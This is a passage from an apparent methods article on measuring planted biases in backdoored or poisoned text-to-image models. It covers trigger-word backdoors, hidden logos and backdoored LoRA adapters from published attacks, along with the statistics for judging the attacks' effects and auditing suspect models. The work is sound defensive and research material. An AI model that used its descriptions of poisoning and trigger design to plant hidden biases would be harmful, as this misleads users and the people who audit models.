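The same calculation for the top hat gives an impossible answer. The denominator is about 0.75, and the poisoned model's 47.4% becomes 38.9%, which is plausible. The clean model's 6.9% becomes

$$\frac{0.069 + 0.820 - 1}{0.935 + 0.820 - 1} \approx -0.15$$

or minus 15%. LLaVA found top hats in about 414 of the clean model's 6,000 pictures. With a false-alarm rate of 18%, it would have found more than 1,000 even if Einstein had been bareheaded in every one.

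Chance is an unlikely explanation, since 24 false alarms among 133 pictures are compatible with a true rate of roughly 12% to 25%, well above 6.9%. More likely, LLaVA makes fewer false alarms on the clean model's pictures. A poisoned model that has learned to put a hat on Einstein may sometimes draw a bowler or a shapeless dark object on his head, and LLaVA and a person could easily disagree about those pictures. The clean model presumably leaves him bareheaded most of the time, and those pictures are easy to classify as unbiased. This explanation is a guess, because Naseh and colleagues don't describe the pictures that caused the disagreements.

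The 500 validation pictures don't look like a random sample of the poisoned model's test pictures either. LLaVA found hats in 73.4% of them, compared with 47.4% of the pictures from the 300 varied prompts. That is close to the 74.3% from the single prompt "Einstein writing a letter". If the validation pictures came mostly from a few simple prompts, the error rates measured on them may not apply to the long prompts in the main test, even for the same model.

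In the top-hat result, LLaVA's false-alarm rate on the clean pictures can't be much above 6.9%, so the true clean rate is between zero and about 7%. If the poisoned model's corrected rate of 38.9% is right, the excess bias is between 31 and 39 points, which is large but smaller than the reported 40.5.

For skin tone, the clean model's pictures may well be harder to classify. The attackers trained the poisoned model on pictures of doctors whom the prompt described as black, so it probably produces mostly clear cases, while a clean model produces more doctors with intermediate skin tones. An evaluator can't predict which model's pictures will cause more errors, so has to check the judge on both. The check matters most when the excess is small. A false-alarm rate five points higher on one model's pictures barely affects the doctor result, but it could create an apparent excess of four or five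 points where none exists.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids carrying error rates from one set of pictures to another. The judge labels all $N$ pictures from one model and one class of prompts. People then label a random sample of $n$ pictures from the same source, and the evaluator uses the sample to correct the judge's average:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(H_j - J_j\right)$$

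$J$ is the judge's label and $H$ is the human label, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first term is the ordinary bias rate, and the second is the judge's average error.

In an invented example, people find top hats in 12 of 300 random pictures from the clean Einstein model, while LLaVA labels 21 of the same 300 as having them. The correction is −9/300, or −3 percentage points, which lowers the clean rate from 6.9% to 3.9%. The evaluator would correct the poisoned model's rate the same way, using a separate sample from that model, so LLaVA's errors can differ between the two models.

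The method is more precise than using the human labels alone, because the judge's errors vary less than the feature does. With a judge as accurate as LLaVA was on skin tone, adding 6,000 machine labels to 500 human labels cuts the standard error from 1.4 points to about 0.8. For the top hat, it falls only from 2.0 to 1.5 points. These figures assume the pictures are independent. A poor judge adds little precision, but it doesn't bias the result as long as the human sample is random.

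When the feature is rare, a random sample contains few pictures that show it. Annotators could instead check all 414 clean pictures in which LLaVA detected a top hat, plus a random sample of the remaining 5,586, and weight each group by its size. The first group would show how many of the detected hats are real, and the second how many hats LLaVA missed. In either design, the annotators should see pictures from both models in shuffled order, without knowing which model made which, because they may be quicker to see the bias if they know a picture came from the poisoned model.

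### Skin tone, gender and age

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth, which is reasonable for an object such as a top hat but less so for traits such as age or gender. A generated doctor has no ancestry, date of birth or gender identity, so an annotator can only report how the figure looks. Two careful annotators can disagree about whether the same face is dark-skinned or old, and no record exists to settle it.

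An evaluator can measure how people perceive a picture, which is also what the attacker wants to influence, so it makes sense to have several people label each picture and to report how often they disagree. Naseh and colleagues give one human rate per feature and no figure for disagreement among people. This makes the 97.6% agreement between LLaVA and people on skin tone hard to interpret. LLaVA is as good as another annotator if two people also agree on about 97.6% of such pictures, but noticeably worse if they agree on 99.5%.

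Annotators from different countries may also disagree about who counts as "dark-skinned". A reference chart such as the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone Scale gives them the same points of comparison. The evaluator can then report the whole distribution of shades for both models, so that readers can apply their own cut-off.

A chart doesn't remove the effect of lighting. One example prompt that Naseh and colleagues give for their training pictures includes the words "dim library ambiance". If the training also made the poisoned model's scenes darker, the same doctor would look darker-skinned to both people and LLaVA, and some of the measured excess would come from lighting. Lighting is unlikely to explain 62.6 points, but an evaluator could check its effect by comparing the brightness of the backgrounds in the two models' pictures.

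Details unrelated to the person in a picture can also sway vision-language models. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) altered features other than gender in test pictures, for instance by changing colours or masking objects, and measured gender bias again. Masking 10% of the objects shifted the bias scores of LLaVA-OneVision, a later model in the LLaVA family, by an average of 20.1%, and those of a common version of CLIP by 16.6%. These results suggest that the surroundings affect how such models handle gender, but changes in a bias score don't show how often either model mislabels a face.

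Fine-tuning a model to add the professor backdoor may change the rooms, clothes and props around the professor as well as the professor's apparent gender, so a judge that relies on those cues could count more or fewer women than people would. One test is to crop each picture to the face and run the judge again. If the excess bias shrinks a lot, some of it came from the background. The judge will also make errors on the cropped pictures, since people use hair and clothing to judge gender, so the evaluator would need human labels for a sample of those pictures too.

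## Which clean model to compare with

For the doctor backdoor, Naseh and colleagues compare the poisoned model's 80.8% with 18.2% for a model they label "clean". They don't say whether they trained the clean model any further. It is most likely the public Stable Diffusion 2, although a phrase in their appendix about models "tailored to the respective bias categories" could mean that each backdoor had its own clean model. The difference matters because the poisoned model was trained on 1,200 new pictures that were not used to train the public model.

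An evaluator could compare the 80.8% with any of four rates. Naseh and colleagues report two of them.

| Comparison | Bias rate | What the gap to 80.8% contains |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, triggered prompts | 18.2%, if "clean" means the public model | The poison, plus ordinary effects of fine-tuning |
| Control fine-tune, triggered prompts | Not reported | The poison, if the training matches in every other way |
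| Poisoned model, ordinary prompts | 7.7% | The trigger, plus ordinary differences between the two sets of prompts |
| Original model, openly asked for a dark-skinned doctor | Not reported | How far the backdoor falls short of an explicit request |

### What harmless training changes

Fine-tuning makes a model's output look more like its new training pictures. All 1,200 in the doctor experiment came from Midjourney, whose pictures have their own typical library lighting and their own mix of ages and skin tones for doctors. Only 400 of the pictures carried the planted bias, but the model could pick up Midjourney's tendencies from all of them. If Midjourney draws dark-skinned doctors more often than Stable Diffusion does, part of the rise from 18.2% would have happened without an attacker. If it draws them less often, fine-tuning on unpoisoned Midjourney pictures would have lowered the rate,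 and a comparison with the public model understates the effect of the poisoning.

Training settings can also have an effect. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned every model at 512 by 512 pixels, but Stable Diffusion XL is built for 1,024 by 1,024. Training at the smaller size could change how closely the model frames a person, and so whether a president's tie is in view.

*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) measures this kind of drift. The experiment started with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited to reduce gender bias in pictures of six professions. Ordinary fine-tuning by any of four methods shifted the gender ratio for all six. The average shift was 0.057 with DreamBooth, and full fine-tuning moved "CEO" and "Farmer" by 0.20 each. If the ratio is a simple share of pictures, 0.20 means 20 points, which is about a third of the doctor backdoor's excess bias and most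 of the old-person backdoor's 24.9 points. The drift in an ordinary model is probably smaller, because fine-tuning may have undone a recent edit here.

Bias rates can also drift in a model with no backdoor to remove. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a face generator to score higher on PickScore, a program that predicts which pictures people prefer. Using a classifier to compare 1,000 faces made from the same seeds before and after, they found changes in age, gender and race. In *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found significant bias in artistic and style-transferred models, while general-purpose models were becoming less biased. Those models differ in more than their fine-tuning, so this is weaker evidence that fine-tuning caused the bias, but it suggests that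 an auditor shouldn't expect a fine-tuned art model to match its parent's bias rates.

Drift on this scale can't explain the doctor or professor results, but it could explain much of a smaller excess.

### Building a control fine-tune

A control fine-tune starts from the same public model as the poisoned one and uses the same number of pictures, from the same source and at the same resolution, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. The closest match for the 400 poisoned pictures is 400 Midjourney pictures of doctors reading, made from prompts that don't mention skin tone. The two training sets then differ only in the feature the attacker chose. If the control used pictures of boats instead, it would never learn how Midjourney draws a doctor reading, and the measured effect of the poison would include that difference.

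In another experiment, Naseh and colleagues mixed the poisoned pictures into training sets of 10,000 to 200,000 images. The bias rate stayed well above the clean model's even when poisoned pictures made up 0.2% of the data. They could have made a nearly perfect control by repeating the training without those 400 pictures. This control would be more useful than in the main experiment, because training on 200,000 pictures can change a model much more than training on 1,200.

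The harmless data also needs checking, because some pictures collected from the web may already contain the target bias. Jang found that models trained on a poisoned model's output also produced the planted logo. Biased pictures in the control data would raise the control's bias rate and hide part of the attack's effect. The evaluator can check for an unusually high rate by running the judge on the control pictures before training.

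### Removing the trigger, or asking openly

Comparing the poisoned model with itself avoids the problem of matching two training runs. For the doctor backdoor, its bias rate is 73.1 points higher on triggered prompts than on ordinary ones, but the clean model's rate also rises between the two sets. Subtracting that rise gives

$$(80.8 - 7.7) - (18.2 - 7.3) = 62.2 \text{ points}$$

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. It cancels any drift that raised the rate equally on all prompts, but not drift that affects only pictures of doctors. Using prompts with "doctor" alone in place of the ordinary ones would remove that drift too:

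$$(80.8 - 33.9) - (18.2 - 16.6) = 45.3 \text{ points}$$

This figure is probably too low, because it also subtracts any effect the poison has on prompts with "doctor" alone. The poisoned model's rate on those prompts is 17.3 points higher than the clean model's, and separating the poison's effect from ordinary drift would require a control fine-tune.

Explicitly asking the clean model for the target feature gives a rough ceiling on the bias rate, since it shows how often the generator can draw the feature and the judge can recognise it. This test would help interpret the Einstein backdoor's 47.4%, which could mean that the backdoor activates about half the time, or that Stable Diffusion 2 often fails to draw a top hat on Einstein even on request. A poisoned model could exceed the ceiling, because it has had extra training on the feature and might draw it more reliably than the clean model.

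### Null comparisons for pictures judged in pairs

Huang's attack changes the mood of a picture, which may show in a person's expression in one picture and a gloomier background in another. It adds a small module to Stable Diffusion 2.1 that shifts the embedding of every prompt. To measure the effect, Huang used each of 1,000 neutral captions about people to generate one picture with the module and one without it, using the same seed for both. Huang then gave LLaVA 1.6 each pair, with the original on the left and the altered picture on the right, and asked it to describe the differences and classify the right-hand picture as more positive, more negative or similar in tone.

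Huang also ran a null comparison, in which both pictures came from the unmodified model, and a ceiling test that added emotional words to the prompt.

| Right-hand picture | More negative | More positive | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the unmodified model | 14.4% | 6.7% | 78.9% |
| With the negative module | 80.2% | 12.8% | 7.0% |
| With the positive module | 14.6% | 83.7% | 1.7% |
| From an openly negative prompt | 89.1% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
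| From an openly positive prompt | 0.0% | 98.0% | 2.0% |

The two pictures in each null pair appear to be identical. Huang says they are in a later test on Stable Diffusion XL, and the similarity scores for the null pairs are exactly 1 in both tests. LLaVA reported a difference in mood between these apparently identical pictures in 21.1% of the null pairs.

Any evaluation that judges pictures in pairs needs a null comparison like this. An evaluator can get a clean rate for single pictures by running the judge on the clean model's pictures. This doesn't work for pairs, because "more negative" describes a relation between two pictures. The evaluator also can't assume that the rate without an attack would be zero, or that it would be one third because there are three possible answers. The instruction to describe differences may prompt the judge to find some, and the judge may favour one side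 or one answer.

When the two pictures were the same, LLaVA rated the right-hand one more negative about twice as often as more positive. The altered picture was always on the right, so this tendency could make the negative module look stronger and the positive one weaker. Swapping the sides for half the pairs would remove the effect.

The null and the ceiling mark 0% and 100% on a scale for the results. The negative module raised the "more negative" rate by 65.8 points and an openly negative prompt raised it by 74.7, so the module had 88% of the prompt's effect. The corresponding figure for the positive module was 84%.

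The null rate also depends on the generator. For pictures of people from Stable Diffusion XL, LLaVA called the right-hand one of two identical pictures "more positive" 46.9% of the time. The positive module raised this to 60.9%, which is a majority but only 14 points above the null rate. Huang attributes the high null rate to Stable Diffusion XL's tendency to make positive pictures. But a picture can't be more positive than an exact copy of itself, so LLaVA was wrong in all of that 46.9% of cases. It may have been answering whether the picture was cheerful, without comparing the two.

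Identical pairs are also too easy a test. Almost any change to the embedding alters some details, and once the pictures differ, LLaVA rarely rates their tone as the same. On FLUX, a newer generator, the negative module cut "same" answers from 70.8% to 0.2%. "More negative" rose from 8.0% to 65.4%, but "more positive" also rose, from 21.2% to 34.4%. A negative module shouldn't make pictures more cheerful, so LLaVA probably gave some of these answers only because the pictures were different.

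A better null would shift the embedding by the same amount in a random direction. The pictures would then differ about as much as in the real test, but with no intended mood. If LLaVA split those pairs evenly between positive and negative, the FLUX result would be only about 15 points above the null, instead of 57. The Stable Diffusion 2.1 result of 80.2% would still be about 30 points above it.

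### Attacks without a trigger

Huang's module affects every prompt, so there are no untriggered prompts on which the altered model should behave normally. An evaluator therefore can't compare the model's outputs with and without a trigger, or calculate a difference in differences. All the evidence of tampering has to come from comparing the altered model with another model.

Huang's attack doesn't retrain the generator, so removing the attack's module restores the original model exactly. That makes the original an unusually good comparison model, because fine-tuning drift can't explain the result.

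Silent Branding has no trigger either, but it involves fine-tuning, so the original model isn't a good enough baseline. Jang trained Stable Diffusion XL on pictures with a small logo blended into them, then counted how often the logo appeared in new pictures. Jang tested on two datasets, one of Midjourney pictures and one of tarot cards, and averaged the results over eight invented logos.

| Share of training pictures with the logo | Logo rate, Midjourney | Logo rate, tarot |
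|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

There is no row for 0%. Jang fine-tuned a control on the same data without logos but reports only its quality scores, which were almost the same as the poisoned model's. Running the logo detector on the control's pictures would have provided that row.

The logos were invented, so a clean model should almost never draw them. But the detector can report logos that aren't there, which Jang lists as a limitation. People confirmed about 85% of the logos it found in the poisoned models' pictures. If the other 15% were all false alarms, there would be nearly 7 in every 100 pictures at the highest poisoning level. The same rate on clean pictures would account for most of the 10.5% in the first row.

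The increase down each column is better evidence, because a constant false-alarm rate would add the same amount to every row. It can't explain why the logo rate more than quadruples on the Midjourney data as the share of poisoned pictures rises. The attack clearly works, but the size of its effect at the lowest share of poisoned pictures remains uncertain.

### Baselines for add-on adapters

Many users customise a generator with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adds a subject or style to a base model. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, hid backdoors in LoRA adapters, a common type. One adapter let the model draw a particular kind of car, but made it draw a cat, a dog or a plane instead when the prompt included "cool car".

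Users download a style or subject adapter to change the pictures, so it should change them even without a backdoor. An adapter trained on Renaissance portraits would probably make people paler and more formally dressed. Compared with the base model, it could seem to have a planted bias toward pale skin. A fair baseline is the same base model with a harmless adapter for the same style or subject.

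Lyu and colleagues trained such an adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The CLIPScore was 33.12 for the base model, 32.36 with the harmless adapter and 31.42 with the backdoored one. The harmless adapter thus lowered the score by 0.76 without any poison, out of a total drop of 1.70. The remaining 0.94 may not all come from the backdoor, because the backdoored adapter was also larger, with 28 million parameters compared with 11 million.

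Lyu and colleagues also used LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, to compare the backdoored adapter with the harmless one on the same prompts and noise. The distance was 0.118. For three rival attacks, which alter the base model itself, the distance from the original base model was 0.135 to 0.148. They call the harmless adapter the stricter benchmark. It is the right one for an adapter, but these distances don't show that the new attack is stealthier than its rivals, because two adapters trained on similar cars should resemble each other more than either resembles the base model.

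They trained another adapter on the poisoned data by the standard method, and its backdoor worked only 5.4% of the time. Its distance from the harmless adapter was 0.117, so a distance close to 0.118 can arise without a working backdoor. Comparing two harmless adapters from separate training runs would show how much of that distance is ordinary variation.

Users often load several adapters at once, and the clean baseline then needs the same number of harmless adapters. The CLIPScore fell from 31.2 with one backdoored car adapter to 27.3 with four. Lyu and colleagues don't give a score for four harmless adapters, so the drop could come mostly from combining adapters.

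### The luck of a training run

Training a model twice on the same pictures with the same settings gives two different models, because the program shuffles the pictures and adds noise to them at random. The two models will have somewhat different bias rates even if neither is poisoned.

Suppose that $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of the true bias rate across repeated runs, and $\sigma_{\text{img}}^2/N$ is the sampling variance from $N$ generated pictures per model. With $R$ poisoned models and $R$ controls, the variance of the difference between their average rates is

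$$\frac{2}{R}\left(\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{img}}^2}{N}\right)$$

Generating more pictures reduces only the second term, so with one model of each kind, a variance of $2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ always remains. In an invented example where rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two harmless models has a standard deviation of about 7 points. This falls to about 4 points with three runs of each kind and about 3 with five. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of models but report one rate per condition, with no spread between repeated runs. The results from Huang, Jang and Lyu and colleagues don't include a spread either.

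Chance is unlikely to explain the doctor backdoor's 62.6-point increase in bias rate, especially since all six backdoors raised the rate. But it could well explain differences of a few points. Chance can also hide a real difference, so finding one poisoned model whose bias rate on ordinary prompts is within half a point of the clean model's doesn't prove that the attack usually leaves those prompts unaffected.

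Repeated runs allow a simple test of whether poisoning raises the bias rate. If poisoning had no effect, any ordering of three poisoned models and three controls by bias rate would be equally likely, so the poisoned models would have a one in 20 chance of having the three highest rates. With four of each, the chance of the poisoned models having the four highest rates would be one in 70. Repeated runs would also show whether the attack works every time or only in some runs, which an average can hide.

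A researcher estimating how well the method usually works has to include every run. An attacker can discard models with low bias scores, as the automated system of Naseh and colleagues does, but averaging only the remaining models would make the estimate too high.

An auditor with a single suspicious model can't repeat the attacker's training, but can fine-tune several harmless models from the same public model on similar pictures. If the harmless models' bias rates on the suspected prompts range from 12% to 25%, a rate of 27% in the suspicious model is weak evidence of a backdoor, while a rate of 80% would be very hard to explain by harmless fine-tuning.

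## Prompts, seeds and sample size

The rates compared so far come from 300 varied prompts with 20 seeds each. Naseh and colleagues first ran a simpler test, with a single short prompt per backdoor and 1,000 seeds, and found much higher bias rates.

| Prompt, after "A photo of" | Target bias | One prompt, 1,000 seeds | 300 prompts, 20 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| a doctor reading a book | Dark-skinned doctor | 100% | 80.8% |
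| a chinese person eating food | Old Chinese person | 100% | 68.8% |
| a professor, cinematic | Female professor | 99.4% | 68.5% |
| a president writing a letter | Bald president with red tie | 88.6% | 64.6% |
| Einstein writing a letter | Einstein in a top hat | 74.3% | 47.4% |

### What a thousand seeds can establish

The gaps between the last two columns range from 19 to 31 points, far too large to be explained by random variation between seeds. With 1,000 seeds, the 95% margin of error on Einstein's 74.3% is ±2.7 points. That margin applies only to the prompt "Einstein writing a letter". Using a million seeds would shrink it to ±0.1 points but still wouldn't measure the rate for "Einstein in a Parisian cafe writing postcards", another of the test prompts.

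The backdoor may work better with short prompts because they contain little besides the trigger words, while long prompts add details that compete with them. Separate rates for the three prompt lengths in the test set would help to check this guess, but the published table combines the results.

The single-prompt test also lacks a clean model for comparison. The poisoned model drew an old person in every picture for "a chinese person eating food", but the clean model might already do so most of the time. The clean model's 43.9% on the varied prompts can't rule this out, because a model's rate on one prompt can differ greatly from its rate on varied prompts, as the poisoned model's rose from 68.8% to 100%.

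Psychologists call this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, after a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), which applies the idea to claims about GPT-4, retells Clark's thought experiment. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests people on them, and finds a significantly higher score for the nouns. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Each result may be right for the words tested, but both experimenters are wrong to generalise to all nouns and verbs, because they analysed the chosen words as if no others mattered.

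### Where the 300 prompts came from

Naseh and colleagues built the larger set because they recognised that a single prompt was unrealistic. For prompts with only one trigger word, they used real prompts from Midjourney and DiffusionDB (a public collection of users' Stable Diffusion prompts) and had GPT-4 write more. Real prompts with both trigger words were too rare, so GPT-4 wrote all the prompts of that kind. The researchers asked GPT-4 for about ten prompts at a time, specified the length, required a different location and context for each, and gave four sample sentences in every request.

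The published GPT-4 requests for the old-person backdoor reveal two problems. The first is that some of the "triggered" prompts may lack half of the trigger. The request for short prompts puts "eating" in quotation marks, but three of its four samples use "tasting", "snacking on" or "sampling" instead. If GPT-4 followed the samples closely, 75 of the 100 short prompts contained "Chinese" but not "eating". The poisoned model's bias rate on prompts with "Chinese" alone was 42.6%, so its rate on the 225 prompts with the full trigger would have to be about 77.5% to produce the overall 68.8%. The same calculation raises the clean rate from 43.9% to 47.8%, and the excess bias from 24.9 points to about 30. The problem should affect only the short prompts, because the requests for medium and long ones explicitly require the word "eating".

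Second, many of the prompts may state the person's age. Of the 12 sample sentences for the three lengths, three describe a teenager, one a young woman and one an elder. Both models will presumably draw an old person for "elder" and rarely draw one for "teenager". This could explain part of the drop from 100% on the single prompt, which doesn't mention age, to 68.8% on the varied ones.

An evaluator can avoid both problems by searching every prompt for the trigger words and removing prompts that mention or contradict the target feature. For a gender target, that includes prompts with "he" or "his".

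Even after that cleaning, the bias rate is measured on prompts that GPT-4 writes in answer to these requests, with a third of them at each length. Real users may mostly type short prompts. Suppose the bias rates were 90% on short prompts, 80% on medium ones and 70% on long ones. The equal mix gives 80%, but the rate would be 86% on a service where 70% of prompts are short, 20% medium and 10% long. Reporting the three rates separately would let readers calculate the rate for their own mix.

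GPT-4 also wrote the prompts for the doctored training pictures. The test prompts may therefore resemble the training prompts more closely than a user's prompts would, and the measured bias rate may be somewhat higher than the rate in real use. Testing with prompts written by people who know the two trigger words but haven't seen the training data would show whether this matters.

### The design effect

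Six thousand pictures from 300 prompts provide less information than the same number from 6,000 prompts. If the first few pictures for "a Chinese elder eating mooncakes" all show an old person, the rest probably will too, so each extra seed adds little.

The within-prompt correlation, $\rho$, measures how much pictures from one prompt resemble each other on the feature being counted. It is 0 if every prompt has the same bias rate, and 1 if each prompt either always or never produces the feature. Let $p$ be the overall bias rate, so that a single yes-or-no label has variance $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$. For $K$ pictures from one prompt, the variance of their average is the sum of $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances, divided by $K^2$:

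$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2}{K^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\big[1 + (K-1)\rho\big]$$

Averaging over $n$ independently chosen prompts divides this variance by $n$. The result is the usual variance for $nK$ independent pictures, $\sigma^2/(nK)$, multiplied by the factor in brackets, which is called the design effect.

With 20 seeds per prompt and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 6,000 pictures are equivalent to about 900 independent ones. More seeds would barely help, because the effective sample can't exceed $n/\rho$, which is 1,000 for 300 prompts. Using fifty times as many seeds would raise it only from about 900 to about 998. The 1,000 pictures of "Einstein writing a letter" all come from one prompt, so they provide about as much evidence about prompts in general as three independent pictures.

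Naseh and colleagues don't report rates for individual prompts, so the true $\rho$ is unknown, but their single-prompt results allow a rough check. If those prompts were drawn at random from the larger population, the squared gap between a prompt's rate and the overall rate would average $\rho\,p(1-p)$. Dividing each squared gap by $p(1-p)$ gives estimates of $\rho$ from 0.24 to 0.45, averaging about a third. These probably overstate $\rho$, because all five gaps are in the same direction and the prompts were unusually simple.

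Tests of language models suggest a similar range for $\rho$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares the standard errors of test scores with and without allowing for related questions. On a mathematics test that asks each of 250 questions in ten languages, allowing for them multiplied the standard error by 1.88. Squaring that gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a $\rho$ of 0.28. The same calculation gives a $\rho$ of about 0.09 for one reading test and 0.54 for another, both with several questions per passage. An evaluator of image generators should use values from language tests only as placeholders and estimate $\rho$ from the labels for each model and class of prompt.

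The doctor result doesn't depend on the exact design effect. If the pictures were independent, the excess bias of 62.6 points would be 88 standard errors from zero. A design effect of 6.7 reduces that to 34 and gives a 95% confidence interval of about 59 to 66 points.

### When a small difference depends on the prompts

The yellow-wall backdoor is a harder case. On prompts that contain "writing" but not "president", the poisoned model drew a yellow wall in 22.9% of pictures and the clean model in 20.4%. If these rates also come from 300 prompts with 20 seeds each, treating the pictures as independent gives a standard error of 0.75 points for the difference and a z-score of 3.3. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 1,000 tests.

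| Assumed $\rho$ | Design effect | Effective sample per model | z-score for 22.9% against 20.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6,000 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 3,077 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 2,069 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 896 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 571 | 1.0 |

A $\rho$ of 0.1 is enough to bring the z-score close to the usual significance threshold of 1.96. At a $\rho$ of 0.3, the z-score falls to 1.3, and chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one test in five.

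Ignoring the design effect can produce many false findings. If two identical models are each tested on their own random set of 300 prompts, with 20 seeds per prompt and a $\rho$ of 0.3, a test that treats the pictures as independent would report a significant difference about 45% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated psychology experiments with this kind of flaw and found false-positive rates at least ten times too high in extreme cases.

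The table treats the two models as independent samples, which overstates the uncertainty in the difference between their bias rates if both ran the same prompts. Some scenes, such as a writer in a sunlit study, probably lead to yellow walls in both models. If the random sample of prompts happened to include many such scenes, both rates would be higher, and much of that increase would cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other.

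### Pairing the two models

To use this, the evaluator calculates the poisoned model's rate minus the clean model's for each prompt. If $d_i$ is the difference for prompt $i$ and $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, the standard error of the excess bias is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar{d}) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar{d})^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

This formula accounts for both clustering and pairing. It treats each prompt as one observation, so seeds can't inflate the sample size, and it requires no estimate of $\rho$. For a single model's bias rate, the evaluator replaces the differences with that model's rate for each prompt.

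Pairing helps most when the same prompts tend to produce the feature in both models. The table below shows how much it could help in the yellow-wall case, again assuming a $\rho$ of 0.3 in each model.

| Correlation between the models' rates for each prompt | Standard error, in points | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 4.0 |

A poisoned model is a fine-tuned copy of a clean one, so their outputs are plausibly highly correlated on prompts without the full trigger. The 2.5-point difference may well be statistically significant, but the published percentages aren't enough to tell. Anyone with the labels for each prompt could test this in a few lines of code. Even a significant difference could come from ordinary fine-tuning or random variation between training runs.

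Using the same seeds on both models can reduce the error further, because a fine-tuned image generator often turns the same starting noise into a composition similar to the original model's. Much of the variation between seeds then cancels too, whereas Miller assumes that two language models' random errors on a question are unrelated. The evaluator should still use a different set of seeds for each prompt. If the evaluator used seeds 1 to 20 for all 300 prompts, a seed whose noise favoured warm colours could raise the yellow-wall rate across the whole test, and the formula above would not account for this source of error.

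A bootstrap is more convenient for the ratio or the odds ratio, whose standard errors are harder to calculate. The computer draws 300 prompts at random from the original 300, with repeats allowed, keeps all the pictures from both models for each one, and recalculates the ratio. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the ratios form the confidence interval. Resampling individual pictures would repeat the mistake of treating pictures from the same prompt as independent.

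*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) asks each question in several paraphrases, so it resamples whole questions. It cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. At a design effect of 6.7, the naive standard error is about 61% too small.

The prompts may not be independent, because GPT-4 wrote about ten per request, and repeated requests with the same sample sentences probably produced many similar scenes of noodles on benches and dumplings at night markets. If so, 300 prompts provide less information than 300 independent ones would. More varied requests would help more than any statistical correction, but the evaluator can also treat each request as a cluster, which leaves only about 30 clusters. For grouped prompts, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language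 model research in psychology* (2025) recommends clustered standard errors with a small-sample correction, citing simulations in which they were more accurate than a bootstrap.

An evaluation with a control fine-tune compares three models: the original, the control and the poisoned one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models by fitting one regression with questions as a random effect. The regression also makes it easier to correct for the number of comparisons. Naseh and colleagues report six backdoors on four kinds of prompt each, or 24 comparisons between a poisoned and a clean model. At the 5% level, one or two of the 24 would look significant even if none of the models differed.

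### Rates of 0% and 100%

The standard error of a proportion is $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/N}$, which is zero when every picture shows the feature or none does. Taken literally, it would make 50 successes out of 50 proof that the attack never fails. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

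Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $N$ is the number of independent pictures, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For an observed rate of 50 out of 50, the interval runs from 92.9% to 100%.

An evaluator who needs only a lower limit can use the lowest true rate that would still give 50 successes in a row at least 5% of the time. Solving $p^{50} = 0.05$ gives 94.2%. By the same reasoning, if a feature appears in none of $N$ independent pictures, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/N$ (the rule of three). Zero out of 100 is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

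Clustering weakens these limits. On ordinary prompts, the poisoned president model produced no bald presidents with red ties in 6,000 pictures. The upper limit is 0.05% if the pictures are independent. If they came from 300 prompts and each prompt either always or never produced the feature, the limit would be 3/300, or 1%. Because $\rho$ can't be estimated when there are no hits, we can't tell from the data which case is closer to the truth.

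*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the meaning of a whole scene as the trigger, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however the prompt words it. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on 100 new prompts written by GPT-5. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the false-trigger rate was 0.0% on 100 prompts that omitted two elements of the scene, such as the animal and the place.

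Other false-trigger rates for sets of 100 prompts include 17.8% and 14.5%, so the tests must have used more than one picture per prompt. Counting prompts instead of pictures gives more cautious limits: a lower limit of about 97% for the success rate and an upper limit of about 3% for the false-trigger rate. Even these limits may be too tight, because 100 rewordings of one scene are less varied than 100 separate scenes.

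### Choosing a model on the prompts used to report it

A confidence interval assumes that the evaluator would have reported the result whatever it was. This assumption fails when the evaluator tests many checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and reports the best score.

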